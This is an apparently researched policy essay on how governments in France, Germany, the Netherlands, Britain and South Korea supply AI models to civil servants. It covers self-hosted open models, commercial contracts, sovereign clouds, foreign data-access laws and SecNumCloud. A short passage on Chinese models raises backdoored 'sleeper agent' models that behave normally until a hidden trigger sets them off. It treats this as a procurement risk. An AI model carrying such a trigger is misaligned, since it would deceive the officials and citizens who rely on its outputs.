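The German federal IT centre, ITZBund, has a shared platform, KIPITZ, which can run models on the centre's own servers or connect to models elsewhere. In France, the state's central digital directorate, DINUM, started an AI incubator called ALLiaNCE in the summer of 2023 and gave ministries a shared interface named Albert API. Ministries' developers connect their software to it, and DINUM maintains the models behind it. In June 2025 the government told a member of parliament in a written answer (*Développement de l'intelligence artificielle dans la fonction publique*, Assemblée nationale) that Albert API provides translation, summaries, chat assistants and help with programming.

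DINUM's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) says Albert API uses the best open models. In 2024 the incubator spent €1.2 million on eight products with ministries and other public bodies. All eight ran on Albert API and on cloud hosting certified under SecNumCloud, the French state's security label. One of them transcribed 5,500 hours of university teaching videos. DINUM values that work at €11 million, which looks generous because it is about nine times the amount spent on all eight products.

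Albert was originally the name of an assistant and now refers to the underlying infrastructure. DINUM's *Albert API* describes the service as the directorate's own copy of OpenGateLLM, open-source software that the French state developed. Officials have a separate assistant for everyday chat. Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026) reports that the government gave it to about a million state employees in June 2026, after 10,000 had tried it. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that the government also barred them from tools like ChatGPT in favour of a French model.

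Albert has had little funding. From 2023 to 2025 DINUM committed €8.7 million to AI, less than half of what the national employment agency committed, according to IGAS's *AI and the public administration* (2026). That report, by three French government inspectorates, calls the country's funding low and fragmented. La Lettre's *David Amiel cherche à freiner les dépenses des agents de l'État* (2026) reported that by October 2026 token charges, which rise with use, were increasing the state's bills and the government was considering limits on officials' use of AI. A state that runs open models on its own machines pays the same for those machines however much its officials use them.

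#### South Korea's eleven models

South Korea began building a common AI platform for central ministries and local governments in May 2025 and started a pilot that November. The Korean companies Samsung SDS and Naver Cloud supply the platform, and officials share its models and graphics processors. The government wants it to run agents, programs that carry out administrative tasks by themselves. Kim Jang-gyeom, an opposition member of parliament, obtained the list of installed models from the science ministry, and 서 (2026) published it on 8 October in *'삼성SDS 5종·네이버클라우드 6종'⋯정부 '공무원용 AI' LLM 모델 살펴보니*.

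| Supplier | Korean models | Foreign models |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung SDS | Samsung LLM, Upstage's Solar Open 2 | Google's Gemma 4 Vision, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama 3.3 |
| Naver Cloud | Naver's HCX-GOV-Think, LG's K-EXAONE | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and two LLM42 models built on Google's Gemma |

Seven of the eleven models are foreign, and critics say officials' AI should not depend so heavily on other countries. People in the industry reply that Korean models would be preferable but cannot replace the foreign ones right away, and that the government should add more Korean models over time. They also defend having several models, since different ones suit drafting, searching and translating.

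The count of seven needs some care because it includes GPT-OSS twice, once for each supplier, and two models adapted from Google's Gemma. If adapted models count as foreign, SEA-LION v3 would be a foreign model in Singapore. The count also includes GPT-OSS as if it were a ChatGPT subscription, although OpenAI published it as a file that Samsung SDS has already installed. OpenAI cannot switch off GPT-OSS in Seoul, but it can decline to release a successor. The critics' concern is reasonable here, especially since one of Naver Cloud's recent additions was Nvidia's model.

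### Self-hosting on Amazon's machines

Britain's Department for Business and Trade calls its open models "self-hosted", although they run on Amazon's cloud. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025), written by a data scientist at the department, explains why it runs them. Staff wanted to sort the articles of free trade agreements by topic, extract data from long documents, analyse responses to consultations and measure the tone of parliamentary debates. They feared that public tools could expose trade negotiations or personal data from businesses. Some teams had been running open models on ordinary processors, which are too slow for the stronger models.

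The department now rents graphics processors through an Amazon service and runs open models there, on a private network that is cut off from the public internet and open only to authorised staff. Fifteen people took part in the first trial. Lambert reports strong engagement and no critical problems, though a trial of that size can't show much more. She names cost as one of the biggest challenges. The department shares the machines between teams and is testing whether larger models can run on smaller machines.

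The department chooses the model and decides when to replace it, as SSC-ICT does for Dutch ministries, but Amazon owns the hardware. This is probably the easiest form of the middle route for a department with few specialists to copy. It gives the least protection to a government that worries about American companies in general.

### Depending on the next release

A model that a ministry has downloaded will keep working, but Lu and colleagues expect a model that is adequate today to fall behind within months, and officials who notice will switch to other tools. A government on this route therefore needs a steady supply of new open models from companies that have no obligation to provide them. The German projects gave no weight to influence over suppliers when they chose a model. Wachsmann and colleagues explain that most projects had no supplier to influence, but this also leaves those projects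 with no way to ensure that new models keep coming.

When an agency changes models, it can keep its document archive, search software, tests and training examples, but it must repeat any continued pre-training and fine-tuning, because these change the weights of one particular model. This favours light adaptation, since an agency that relies on document search can change models in days, while SEA-LION's team has to do another round of training.

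Using models from several developers reduces the risk that one of them will stop publishing. Austria's innovation ministry (BMIMI) made "Vielfalt statt Monokultur" (diversity instead of monoculture) a guiding principle in *Wissenschaftliche Vorbereitung eines LLMs für die öffentliche Verwaltung*, its preparatory study for a public-sector language model. But variety doesn't help if all the developers stop publishing at once. Wachsmann and colleagues therefore advise the German government to decide quickly whether it wants a fully open European model. They add that the new model must offer practical advantages over existing ones on the day it appears, or the money is wasted. Supporters of national models tend to overlook this condition. Wachsmann and colleagues also worry that the new model could draw funds away from open-source projects that already work.

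### Licences and hidden training data

LLaMA-1's licence is the clearest case of a developer's terms determining what a government could build. Licences have loosened since, but each new version can bring new terms that someone has to read. The German teams rated their legal knowledge at about 5 out of 10, lower than their technical skills. Some kept their applications closed because they found choosing an appropriate licence unclear or too much work. A shared platform helps because one legal team can check a model for every ministry.

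Secret training data is a harder problem. Wachsmann and colleagues found that since 2023 developers have described their data less and less often. They do not think this endangers a ministry's independence, because a ministry that can run the model itself is not locked in. That is a fair answer about control, but it does not address the Dutch national library's objection to models trained on work used without permission.

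A ministry that shares the objection can start from a fully open model such as Apertus. It would give up some quality, but it would know what data the model was trained on and still avoid the cost of pre-training.

### Chinese models

Chinese companies developed 11 of the 25 models whose technical reports Lu and colleagues compare, so a government that excludes Chinese models has far fewer to choose from. Three of the German projects used DeepSeek in early 2025, while South Korea's platform has no Chinese models.

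Some of the unease about Chinese models comes from confusing a model with an app. Officials who type into DeepSeek's own chatbot send their text to a Chinese company, but those who run its weights on a German server do not. Two worries remain even then. The developer may have trained the model to avoid or slant subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, or the model may be a sleeper agent of the kind that GPT-NL's team warns about, which behaves normally until a hidden trigger sets it off. Testing and fine-tuning can reduce the slant. No test can rule out a hidden trigger, so the risk depends on what the model is used for. A model that summarises benefit letters for a caseworker to check can do little harm, while one that can run programs or send messages can do much more.

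These worries also apply to the United States. In several of ÖFIT's interviews, officials described political developments there as directly relevant to the security of European IT. Every foreign model on the Korean platform comes from an American company or builds on an American model. A European ministry that distrusts both China and the United States is left with Mistral, which seven of the German projects had already chosen, and the few models that European public bodies have trained from scratch. Such a ministry can adapt an open model only if some other country has trained one.

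## The case for buying from commercial providers

A ministry that adapts an open model still depends on a company to publish the next one. People who favour buying accept this dependence, but they would rather have a contract with the company than rely on what it chooses to give away. They also think a government gains more from having its officials use a good model than from owning one.

The case for buying starts with the money behind the best models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath in May 2026 that his company was spending €1 billion on research and development that year (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). GPT-NL's whole grant was €13.5 million. Mistral is itself small beside its American rivals. In *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap*, Vota (2025) put the spending of Microsoft, Amazon,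 Google and Meta on AI and cloud infrastructure at more than $100 billion for the first half of 2024.

Vota writes mainly about low- and middle-income countries. He thinks perhaps 10 per cent of uses, such as military work, need a locally controlled system, and that global models do the other 90 per cent better. These shares are his guess, and the 90 per cent includes medical diagnosis, which many European officials would count as sensitive. But TNO splits its own work similarly under the rule "Copilot, unless", which makes Copilot the default and allows exceptions.

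Lensink's answer, that a public model only has to be useful, works for short summaries but not for long files, which GPT-NL handles badly.

### The report behind "doomed"

Lang, Langione and colleagues (2026) at Boston Consulting Group argue in *For Most Countries, AI Sovereignty Is an Illusion. Resilience Is Real* that most countries cannot control every layer of AI, from chips to applications. They recommend "resilience" instead, by which they mean using, adapting and governing AI at home while limiting the riskiest dependencies. TechRadar covered their work under the blunter headline *Countries building national LLMs for 'AI sovereignty' are 'doomed,' analyst says*, though the consultants never used the word "doomed".

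There are two main arguments for buying from commercial providers. The first is that a state that wants to own one layer of AI technology has to keep paying, because its competitors keep improving. It can own a model, but it can't keep the ability to build competitive ones unless it also pays for everything that keeps a model improving. India has assembled a public pool of 62,000 graphics processors, while Microsoft alone reportedly bought about 485,000 in 2024. The second is that the technology may change direction, and money spent on today's kind of model would then be lost.

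Their main example of a national model, Matilda, is weak support for this. A private start-up, Maincode, built the Australian model, and its backers now admit that they need global partners to keep it competitive. This is weak evidence about GPT-NL or Apertus, which have public funding and use public computers. Boston Consulting Group also makes money by advising organisations on changes such as adopting AI.

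The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* calls full self-sufficiency too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible, and Brookings (2026) holds that no country can separate itself entirely from the global foundations of AI. This is true, but the Dutch and Swiss teams used Nvidia processors and did not attempt full self-sufficiency. Lang and colleagues also advise governments to begin by working out how to run critical workloads at home or in their region, which is close to what supporters of government servers want.

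#### Korean vouchers

TechRadar presented South Korea's AI vouchers as the better approach, although Lang and colleagues give them only one paragraph. A small or medium-sized company receives a voucher worth up to about 200 million won (roughly $140,000) to spend on an AI product from a list of approved suppliers. A factory might buy software that spots defects, or a clinic might automate its paperwork. The state pays for use and does not have to choose which model to back. TechRadar's figure of 127,000 businesses reached covers voucher-style digital schemes in general.

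The vouchers go to companies, so ministries could not use them in their current form. The nearest equivalent would be to give each agency a budget for approved suppliers and to drop products that officials stop using. Spending would then depend on what officials use, though small agencies would have to judge AI products themselves.

South Korea has not chosen vouchers over models either. Its government supports domestic developers through a programme associated with the start-up Upstage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic curbs make the case for sovereign AI, Upstage chief says*. The Korean research institute KISDI surveyed 38 experts and concluded that full self-reliance was impossible in the short term, but it still recommended investing in models and cloud computing, as Son reported in DigitalToday.

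### A service that officials will use

Many officials use AI tools without waiting for their government to finish a model. In *Perception des agents publics sur l'arrivée de l'IA au travail* (2026), a survey published by the French government's public transformation directorate (DITP), 55 per cent of respondents said they used AI tools outside the official framework. The sample may lean towards enthusiasts, since 89 per cent already used AI at work. Respondents named poor performance and quality among the three main obstacles.

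The best argument for buying is probably that officials need a good tool now. If the approved tool is slow or weak, they paste their text into a free chatbot, as staff at the Dutch health ministry did. A good commercial service under a negotiated contract protects that text better than even an excellent national model that won't be ready for two years.

The delay also makes the national model outdated. Mensch told the inquiry that people had become able to hand a program a whole day's work only about six months earlier, and that Mistral's engineers had stopped writing code by hand. GPT-NL's team had planned its model in 2023 for much simpler tasks. A ministry that buys from a commercial provider can change what it orders when the technology changes.

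Supporters of public models can fairly reply that bought models age too, and that the seller decides when to retire them, even though a ministry that has spent months testing a version may want to keep it. SEA-LION's team showed that a public institute can keep up by switching to a newer open model. Ageing is therefore a strong argument against training a model from scratch, but a much weaker one against adapting an existing model.

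Buying a service is not always quick either. In Germany, Google and the IT company adesso filed complaints about the tender for a federal AI platform, and the project could proceed only after they withdrew them. Even when a tool is ready, an organisation may fail to use it. *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026), written for the three French inspectorates, cites estimates that 70 to 95 per cent of AI trials never go into regular use. It attributes this more to unclear goals, small budgets and poor planning than to the models. This supports spending on helping staff use the tools, since only 31 per cent of DITP's respondents said their employer had trained them.

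### What a government can demand in a contract

A ministry that buys from a commercial provider can still set conditions. The table lists the main ones and what the company would still control after agreeing to them.

| Demand | What the company promises | What it still controls |
|---|---|---|
| No training | It will not use officials' text, or their ratings of answers, to change a model | The data on which it trained earlier |
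| Deletion | It and its subcontractors will erase text after a fixed time | The systems where the text sits until then |
| Audit | It will keep records and let the customer or an outside expert check them | The design of the model |
| Exit | It will return documents, settings and tuning examples in a usable format | The weights, including any fine-tuned version |
| Dedicated instance | It will run a separate copy of an agreed version for this customer | What it develops next |

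A ban on training does not guarantee deletion. A company may store conversations for a while to detect misuse, and stored text can leak even if nobody trains on it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a company that handles personal data for a customer to follow the customer's instructions, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. But a draft negotiating position may contain no personal data, so the ministry has to protect it through the contract.

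Audits are difficult because an inspector who walks through a data centre learns little about who has read which data. Useful evidence comes from access logs, technical documentation and tests. Cunéo and colleagues want public buyers to require documentation, auditability and traceability from suppliers. A state label such as SecNumCloud saves work because the state checks a host once and every ministry can rely on the result.

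They also want "reversibility", the ability to regain control of a system, stop or change it, and correct its effects. As with open models, leaving a provider is easier for a ministry that relies on document search than for one that has fine-tuned a model.

Project leaders often struggle to draft and negotiate such clauses, so Cunéo and colleagues propose that DINUM and the state's purchasing directorate write standard ones. A small town cannot change Microsoft's terms alone, but a common text would at least let it ask for the same things as a ministry.

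A contract with a foreign supplier cannot bind the supplier's government. In June 2026, the United States barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers. Sung Kim, chief executive of Upstage, told reporters in Seoul that countries should become as self-reliant as they can. The Next Web pointed out that Upstage would profit from such a shift, though Kim may still be right.

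### Sovereign clouds and disconnected servers

American companies have responded to such worries with new products. One is the sovereign cloud, where the provider promises to keep the data in a certain country or region, and sometimes to let only local staff run the machines or to leave the encryption keys with the customer. The service stays connected, so the provider can update it and offer its newest models. The customer relies on the provider's promises, and people disagree about whether foreign law can override them.

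In a disconnected installation, the provider's software and the model's weights are on servers with no connection to outside networks, so the provider cannot receive officials' text or shut the system down remotely.

Microsoft sells this kind of installation with a French model. In July 2026 it announced that customers could run Mistral's latest models inside its products, either through the cloud or in fully "disconnected" environments, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal*. The deal also commits Microsoft to spend billions of dollars on computing capacity in Europe. Hsiao (2026), in *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI*, links the spending to European ministries and companies that keep asking whether they can use strong AI without giving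 up control of their data to American-run infrastructure.

A disconnected installation gives a ministry much of what it would get by hosting an open model, plus a supplier to call when something breaks. But it lacks part of the appeal of buying, because somebody has to carry each update into the building and the model falls behind the version other customers use. The ministry also depends on the supplier for security fixes to the software. A ministry that only wants Mistral's model could skip Microsoft and install it directly, as SSC-ICT did for the Dutch ministries.

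### Buying from a European company

Some governments want to buy from companies outside the United States. Mensch made the case for this to the inquiry, though he has an interest in it, since public customers bring in about 20 per cent of Mistral's revenue. In his opening statement, he said that Europe cannot compete in AI without depending on companies from elsewhere. He thinks it should still make and export some digital services, because a continent that imports all of them has nothing to bargain with. He said the profits would also pay for research in Europe. He asked for large, predictable public orders and argued against scattering subsidies among the companies that use AI.

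Mensch's argument is about the whole economy, and a ministry choosing a summarising tool may reasonably ask what it gains. One answer is flexible terms. Mistral licenses its software for use on a customer's own servers. It also offers governments a service called Forge that lets them train models on their own laws and records while keeping control of the models and the infrastructure. The French armed forces signed a three-year contract that includes on-premises use, according to Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026). Mensch said Mistral claims no say over how the forces use its products.

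Governments that buy from European providers can also choose among hosts. Outscale, a brand of the French software company Dassault Systèmes, runs Mistral's models on servers with the SecNumCloud label, according to Deun's *OUTSCALE enriches its offering with Mistral Embed & Mistral Medium*. Numspot, another French company, is preparing a similar platform for public bodies and regulated industries (LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026)).

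Buying from Mistral partly undercuts the general argument for buying, which is that the best models come from a few American companies. A government that chooses Mistral has decided that a good enough model from a trusted source is worth more than the best one. GPT-NL's supporters argue the same for their model, so they disagree with Mistral's customers about how much quality to give up and who should own the model.

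### How France arrived at one assistant

Alongside Albert, French ministries built general assistants such as GenIAl, MIrAI and PIAG. DINUM had counted more than 140 AI products across the state by the time of the inspectorates' report, with 74 in one ministry and none in some others. Cunéo and colleagues criticised the duplication and recommended secure general-purpose tools for every public official.

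By then a trial with Mistral was under way. Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) reports that Laurent Marcangeli, a government minister, announced a partnership to equip 10,000 civil servants, with the eventual aim of reaching all 5.7 million public servants in France.

Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), an agreement the economy ministry and DINUM signed on 13 November 2025, sets the terms of the trial. DINUM would test Mistral's proprietary models until June 2026 on dedicated Outscale servers with the SecNumCloud label. It would provide a chat assistant running on Mistral Medium 3 or a later version before the end of 2025. The economy ministry would contribute up to about €130,000. DINUM would record what officials needed, to guide purchasing decisions from mid-2026.

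The trial therefore prepared for a purchase from the start. It ran from December 2025 to June 2026 with 10,000 licences, according to DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026). Over the first six months, these users sent more than half a million messages, or about two per user per week. DINUM's *L'Assistant* describes the total as evidence of strong impact.

On 16 June 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced a common "sovereign" assistant for public officials. Lecornu wrote on X that France should not depend on tools developed by foreign powers and had to protect the state's data (Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain" (PM)* (2026)). The assistant chats, transcribes recordings, analyses documents and drafts text. About a million state employees gained access that day. Mistral's figure of 5.7 million includes people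 working for hospitals and local authorities.

The announcement was part of a €655 million package for AI. According to *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government used "sovereign" to mean a tool built and hosted under French control, not rented from an American provider. The trial met that definition, since DINUM supplied the interface, Mistral the model and Outscale the machines. Because the work is split this way, the state can replace the model without making a million people learn a new program.

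In a written question of July 2026, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, the right-wing member of parliament Antoine Valentin objected that the government had not said where it would host the full service, and asked whether the host would have the SecNumCloud label. The November agreement had settled this only for the trial. Valentin also described the roll-out as due by the end of 2026, so the June launch may have been only its first stage.

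### The French-German arrangement with Mistral and SAP

On 18 November 2025, five days after the French trial agreement, France and Germany announced their "intention to establish" a partnership with Mistral and SAP in *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025). The first of its four parts is an ERP system, the software an organisation uses for its accounts, purchases and staff records, with AI built in. The second concerns financial management. Officials would use the model inside their accounting software, in addition to any chat assistant they already have.

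Public progress on the plan has been slow. SAP will not offer its full range on hosting with the SecNumCloud label until 2029, according to LeMagIT's *SAP décline une « souveraineté à la carte »* (2026). In autumn 2026, reports appeared that Germany was pulling out. Gerke wrote in *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* that the framework contract was dead. The German digital ministry denied any withdrawal and said the cooperation was continuing unchanged (heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar*, 2026). Both accounts could be partly true, since governments can drop a framework contract and keep working together.

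Germany has been buying from its own large companies. The digital ministry ranked Deutsche Telekom and SAP first in a tender in which Google and adesso also competed, according to Langkamp's *Telekom to Build Sovereign AI Platform for the German Federal Government*. Federal agencies, states and municipalities are to share the platform, and the ministry has booked €250 million of domestic data-centre capacity to get it started (Converge Digest's *Deutsche Telekom and SAP to Build Sovereign AI for Germany*).

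### Who owns Mistral

Valentin's other objection was that the main investors in Mistral, the company France presents as its champion, are not European. Mensch had already said in May that venture capital funds held less than 30 per cent of the company, and that he would gladly have taken European ones but there were none. Part of the return on Mistral does go to the United States through American funds. The company refuses takeover offers and hopes to list its shares eventually.

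Mistral's ownership has changed since then. Samsung led a €3 billion funding round that closed in September 2026, together with an EU-backed fund and the investment firm PSG Equity (Faisal, 2026, *Deutsche Telekom Puts €100 Million Into Mistral to Bring Sovereign AI*). The round valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, so the new investors together received at most about 14 per cent. Deutsche Telekom, which is building Germany's federal platform, contributed €100 million and is now a shareholder in Mistral. The objection is still partly right, because Samsung is Korean and Microsoft is paying for computing capacity that Mistral needs.

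For a ministry, who controls the company matters more than the nationality of its minority shareholders. GPT-NL belongs to public organisations and is not for sale, whereas Mistral could be sold, although Mensch says he does not intend to sell. A government that buys from Mistral could reduce its risk by requiring the right to keep running its installed version, and to end the contract early, if a foreign company takes over.

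## Whether government servers keep confidential text safer

A ministry that runs a Mistral model on government servers sends no text to Mistral, whoever ends up owning the company. For many officials this is the main reason to use such servers. But parties other than the supplier might also read a confidential text, and the ministry has to do the security work that the supplier would otherwise have done.

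Suppose a ministry lawyer wants a model to summarize a memo on how much the state would pay to settle a lawsuit. The browser encrypts the memo before sending it, so someone listening on the network cannot read it. But a model cannot work on encrypted text, so the server has to decrypt the memo and hold it in memory while it computes the summary. Whoever runs the server can in principle read it there. Customers who keep their own encryption keys protect their stored files, but not the text a model is working on. Some recent processors can hide their memory from the machine's operator, but the customer then has to trust the processor's maker.

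### Four routes for one memo

If the lawyer uses a free chatbot, the company keeps the memo in the account's history, and the ministry does not know that the memo has left its systems. Automated filters may check the memo for misuse, and staff or contractors may read what the filters flag.

When a ministry uses a commercial chatbot under a business contract, a confidential memo goes to the same kind of servers as it would from an official's personal account, and the company has nearly the same technical ability to read it. But the company has made promises about training and deletion, and has agreed to limit which of its employees can look at the memo. The ministry also knows about the arrangement and can check who has used it.

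In a sovereign cloud, the host rather than the chatbot company may be able to read confidential text. In the French trial, the host was Outscale, whose administrators run the machines. Mistral's staff could have read the memo only if they had a role in running the service.

With an on-premises model, the memo travels over the government's network to a government data centre, whose operator decides how long to keep it. The operator is often another part of the state. For example, a memo that the Dutch health ministry sends to Vlam goes to SSC-ICT. Some assistants also search the web, and their search queries can carry a few words of the memo outside the government's network.

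| Arrangement | Who could read the memo | Who decides how long to keep it | Who could order its disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | The company and its subcontractors | The company, within its terms | Courts and agencies in the company's home country, and others with power over it |
| Business contract | The same company, with fewer staff allowed to look | The customer, through the contract | The same authorities |
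| Sovereign cloud | The host's administrators | The customer, through the contract | Authorities in the host's country; foreign ones too if the host falls under their law |
| On-premises | The government's own administrators | The government | The country's own courts, parliament and regulators |

### The chats OpenAI had to keep

A company can keep its promise to delete text only as long as no court forbids it. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, and they wanted the company to stop deleting conversations that might be evidence. On 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*; Wang, 2025). The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

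The preservation order covered temporary chats and answers sent to other companies' software over a paid connection, according to LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve* (2025). OpenAI had previously kept those answers for 30 days, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The day after the order, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, writing that she was making it disregard its commitments to businesses and governments as well as individuals. Wang refused, and later told the company that the order was "not forever" and that nobody would make the chats public, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order, accepting that some users might delete chats because they had used them to infringe copyright (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP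 Suit* (2025)).

By then Wang had clarified the order's scope at a hearing, as OpenAI acknowledged in its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025). OpenAI told customers that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, or businesses whose contracts barred it from storing anything. So an official who had pasted the memo into a free account and deleted it that evening would have left a copy with OpenAI for months. The same would have been true of a ministry with an ordinary paid connection, but not of one with ChatGPT Enterprise or a no-storage contract.

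By October 2025, the court no longer required OpenAI to keep new chats, but the company still had to preserve those it had already set aside, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), by the American law firm Duane Morris.

None of the users was a party to the lawsuit. A court can also order a ministry to keep the logs on its own server, but that court would be in the ministry's own country, and the ministry's lawyers could contest the order.

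### American orders for data stored in Europe

The OpenAI order arose from a private lawsuit. European governments worry more about American authorities, and two laws matter most. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American judge in a criminal investigation can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over a customer's data, even if the provider stores it abroad. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 4* (2026), the record of a parliamentary hearing, Emmanuel Marcovitch of the French Court of Auditors pointed out that the judge can do this without the usual procedures for judicial cooperation between states.

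Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies compel communications and cloud companies to help them collect the messages of foreigners outside the United States for intelligence purposes. A special court approves the general rules each year, but the agencies do not need a warrant for each person. Congress renews the section for limited periods, two years in the 2024 renewal, so its terms can change.

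The lawyer's memo is unlikely to be evidence of a crime, but what another government would accept in a dispute is close to what intelligence agencies ordinarily collect. Section 702 is therefore a greater threat to the memo than the CLOUD Act, although public debate in Europe concentrates on the CLOUD Act, perhaps because of its name. A report by the French Sénat lists both laws, along with Executive Order 12333, the presidential order on American intelligence gathering. It also lists China's intelligence law, which requires companies to support the intelligence services and applies to text typed into DeepSeek's own chatbot.

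#### What Microsoft said under oath

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement heard Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) confirms the date and the witnesses. According to Heise's *Not sovereign*, the inquiry asked about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, which buys for schools and town halls. When asked whether he could guarantee that this data would never go to American authorities without French consent, Carniaux answered "No, I cannot guarantee" it, as translated in All About Industries' *Microsoft confirms US access to EU data even with local hosting*.

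This testimony was closer to a correct statement of American law than to the confession newspapers took it for, and a lawyer for Google or Amazon would have had to say the same. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that the witnesses also said no European company had been affected in recent years and that Microsoft guaranteed by contract to keep EU customers' data in the EU. Storing data in the EU does not exempt it from the CLOUD Act, which applies wherever the data is.

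Microsoft gave a fuller defence, also under oath, in May 2026, when a National Assembly inquiry questioned American cloud companies. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to any foreign authority, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). She said that a CLOUD Act request for the content of files needs a judge's approval and probable cause, that Microsoft contests requests that are too broad or conflict with another country's law, and that it does not hand over customers' encryption keys. She added that the EU had adopted something similar, the e-evidence regulation, which lets authorities in one member state order a cloud provider to produce data wherever it stores them.

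Her comparison is fair for criminal cases, but it does not resolve the concern about section 702, under which agencies need no probable cause of a crime. Outsiders also cannot check her statement about past disclosures, because section 702 orders are secret. Withholding encryption keys protects chatbot text less than stored files, because the model's server has to decrypt the text to process it.

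De Bilbao also said that Microsoft's contracts commit it to respect EU law without exception, which is hard to reconcile with Carniaux's answer. If an American court rejected Microsoft's objections to an order, the company would have to break either the order or the commitment. No such case involving a French public body is publicly known, and a ministry has to decide how much weight to give a possibility that it might never be able to observe.

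#### European rules on sending data abroad

The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. A transfer is simplest when the European Commission has found, in an adequacy decision, that the other country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Otherwise the sender needs safeguards such as standard contract clauses, and has to consider whether the other country's surveillance laws make those safeguards ineffective. A foreign court order alone is not a valid ground for a transfer.

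The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two data-transfer arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, both because of American surveillance. The current one, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023 and covers American companies that sign up to its rules. It relies on an order by President Biden that limits intelligence collection to what is necessary and proportionate and gives Europeans a way to complain. A later president can revoke the order. A member of the French parliament called it vague in a written question published by the Assemblée nationale.

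In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework from another French member of parliament, Philippe Latombe, who then appealed to the Court of Justice. The Commission's approach was still based on adequacy decisions when Marcovitch described it in March 2026. A European ministry can therefore lawfully rely on the framework to use an American chatbot, but it should have a plan in case the Court of Justice annuls this arrangement, as it did the two before it.

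None of this protects the lawyer's memo, which names nobody.

### France's SecNumCloud label

France uses a certification called SecNumCloud to protect cloud data from foreign law. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, gives the label to cloud services that meet its security rules. The host must also be immune from foreign laws that reach across borders, and there are strict limits on who may own and govern it, according to an article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary. American jurisdiction over a company extends to its servers abroad, so a French subsidiary of an American firm does not qualify even if its servers are in Marseille. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, who handles public affairs for Google Cloud, told the Assembly inquiry that the label could not be for Google because the company was American by nationality and capital.

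American technology can still qualify if someone else runs it. The defence company Thales controls S3NS, which offers Google's cloud software and received the label in December 2025. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS but no vote or veto. Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu to do the same with Microsoft's software, on machines physically disconnected from Microsoft's own cloud. In both cases the American company supplies technology but does not hold customers' data.

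Seventeen providers had the label by March 2026. State bodies are required to use one only if a legally protected secret covers the data and a breach could harm public order, public safety, health, life or intellectual property. Marcovitch told the inquiry that ministries had no common rule for deciding which data were that sensitive. The education ministry, for example, let a company in an American group run its staff management software, Virtuo, because it reasoned that a leak would cause none of these harms. Teachers' personnel files arguably deserve more protection. A practical guide on the state's digital website is meant to help administrations decide.

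The price also discourages use. The auditors put the extra cost over conventional hosting at 25 to 45 per cent, excluding the cost of moving existing software. Two ministries have built their own clouds and opened them to the rest of the state, but few others use them. Marcovitch said this was because the ministries invested too little and priced them badly. The label is also French, and France asked for a similar requirement in the planned EU certification scheme but did not get it.

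The best-known case is the Health Data Hub, France's national collection of medical records for research. It first chose Microsoft as its host, which got it running within months. The auditors concluded that this choice had held the platform back, and that a less capable but sovereign platform would probably have been adopted more widely. The argument over who might see the data harmed the platform even though nobody showed that any had leaked. In April 2026 France chose the French company Scaleway as the new host (PYMNTS, *France Moves Health Data Hub to Domestic Cloud Provider in Shift Toward Digital Sovereignty*, 2026).

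### Officials who use something else

Staff can bypass a ministry's choice of tools by using AI tools it has not approved, a practice known as shadow AI. Cunéo and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that this could affect up to 40 per cent of French public officials. Their footnote cites a September 2025 study by the SNDGCT, which represents senior managers in local government. That study found that 40 per cent of local authority staff used AI tools without permission, so Cunéo and colleagues had extended a result about local staff to the whole public service. They qualified the figure with "could" and "up to", but people who quote it tend to drop those words.

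The DITP survey put shadow AI use at 55 per cent, but most of its respondents already used AI at work. Neither figure shows how many people pasted in confidential text, because shadow AI also includes uses such as asking ChatGPT for a synonym.

France had given its officials little alternative to commercial chatbots. In 2024 the government announced that Albert would become the standard tool for all public staff, but the roll-out did not happen. When Cunéo and colleagues reported, the state still had no policy on commercial AI tools on work computers. The common assistant arrived only that June.

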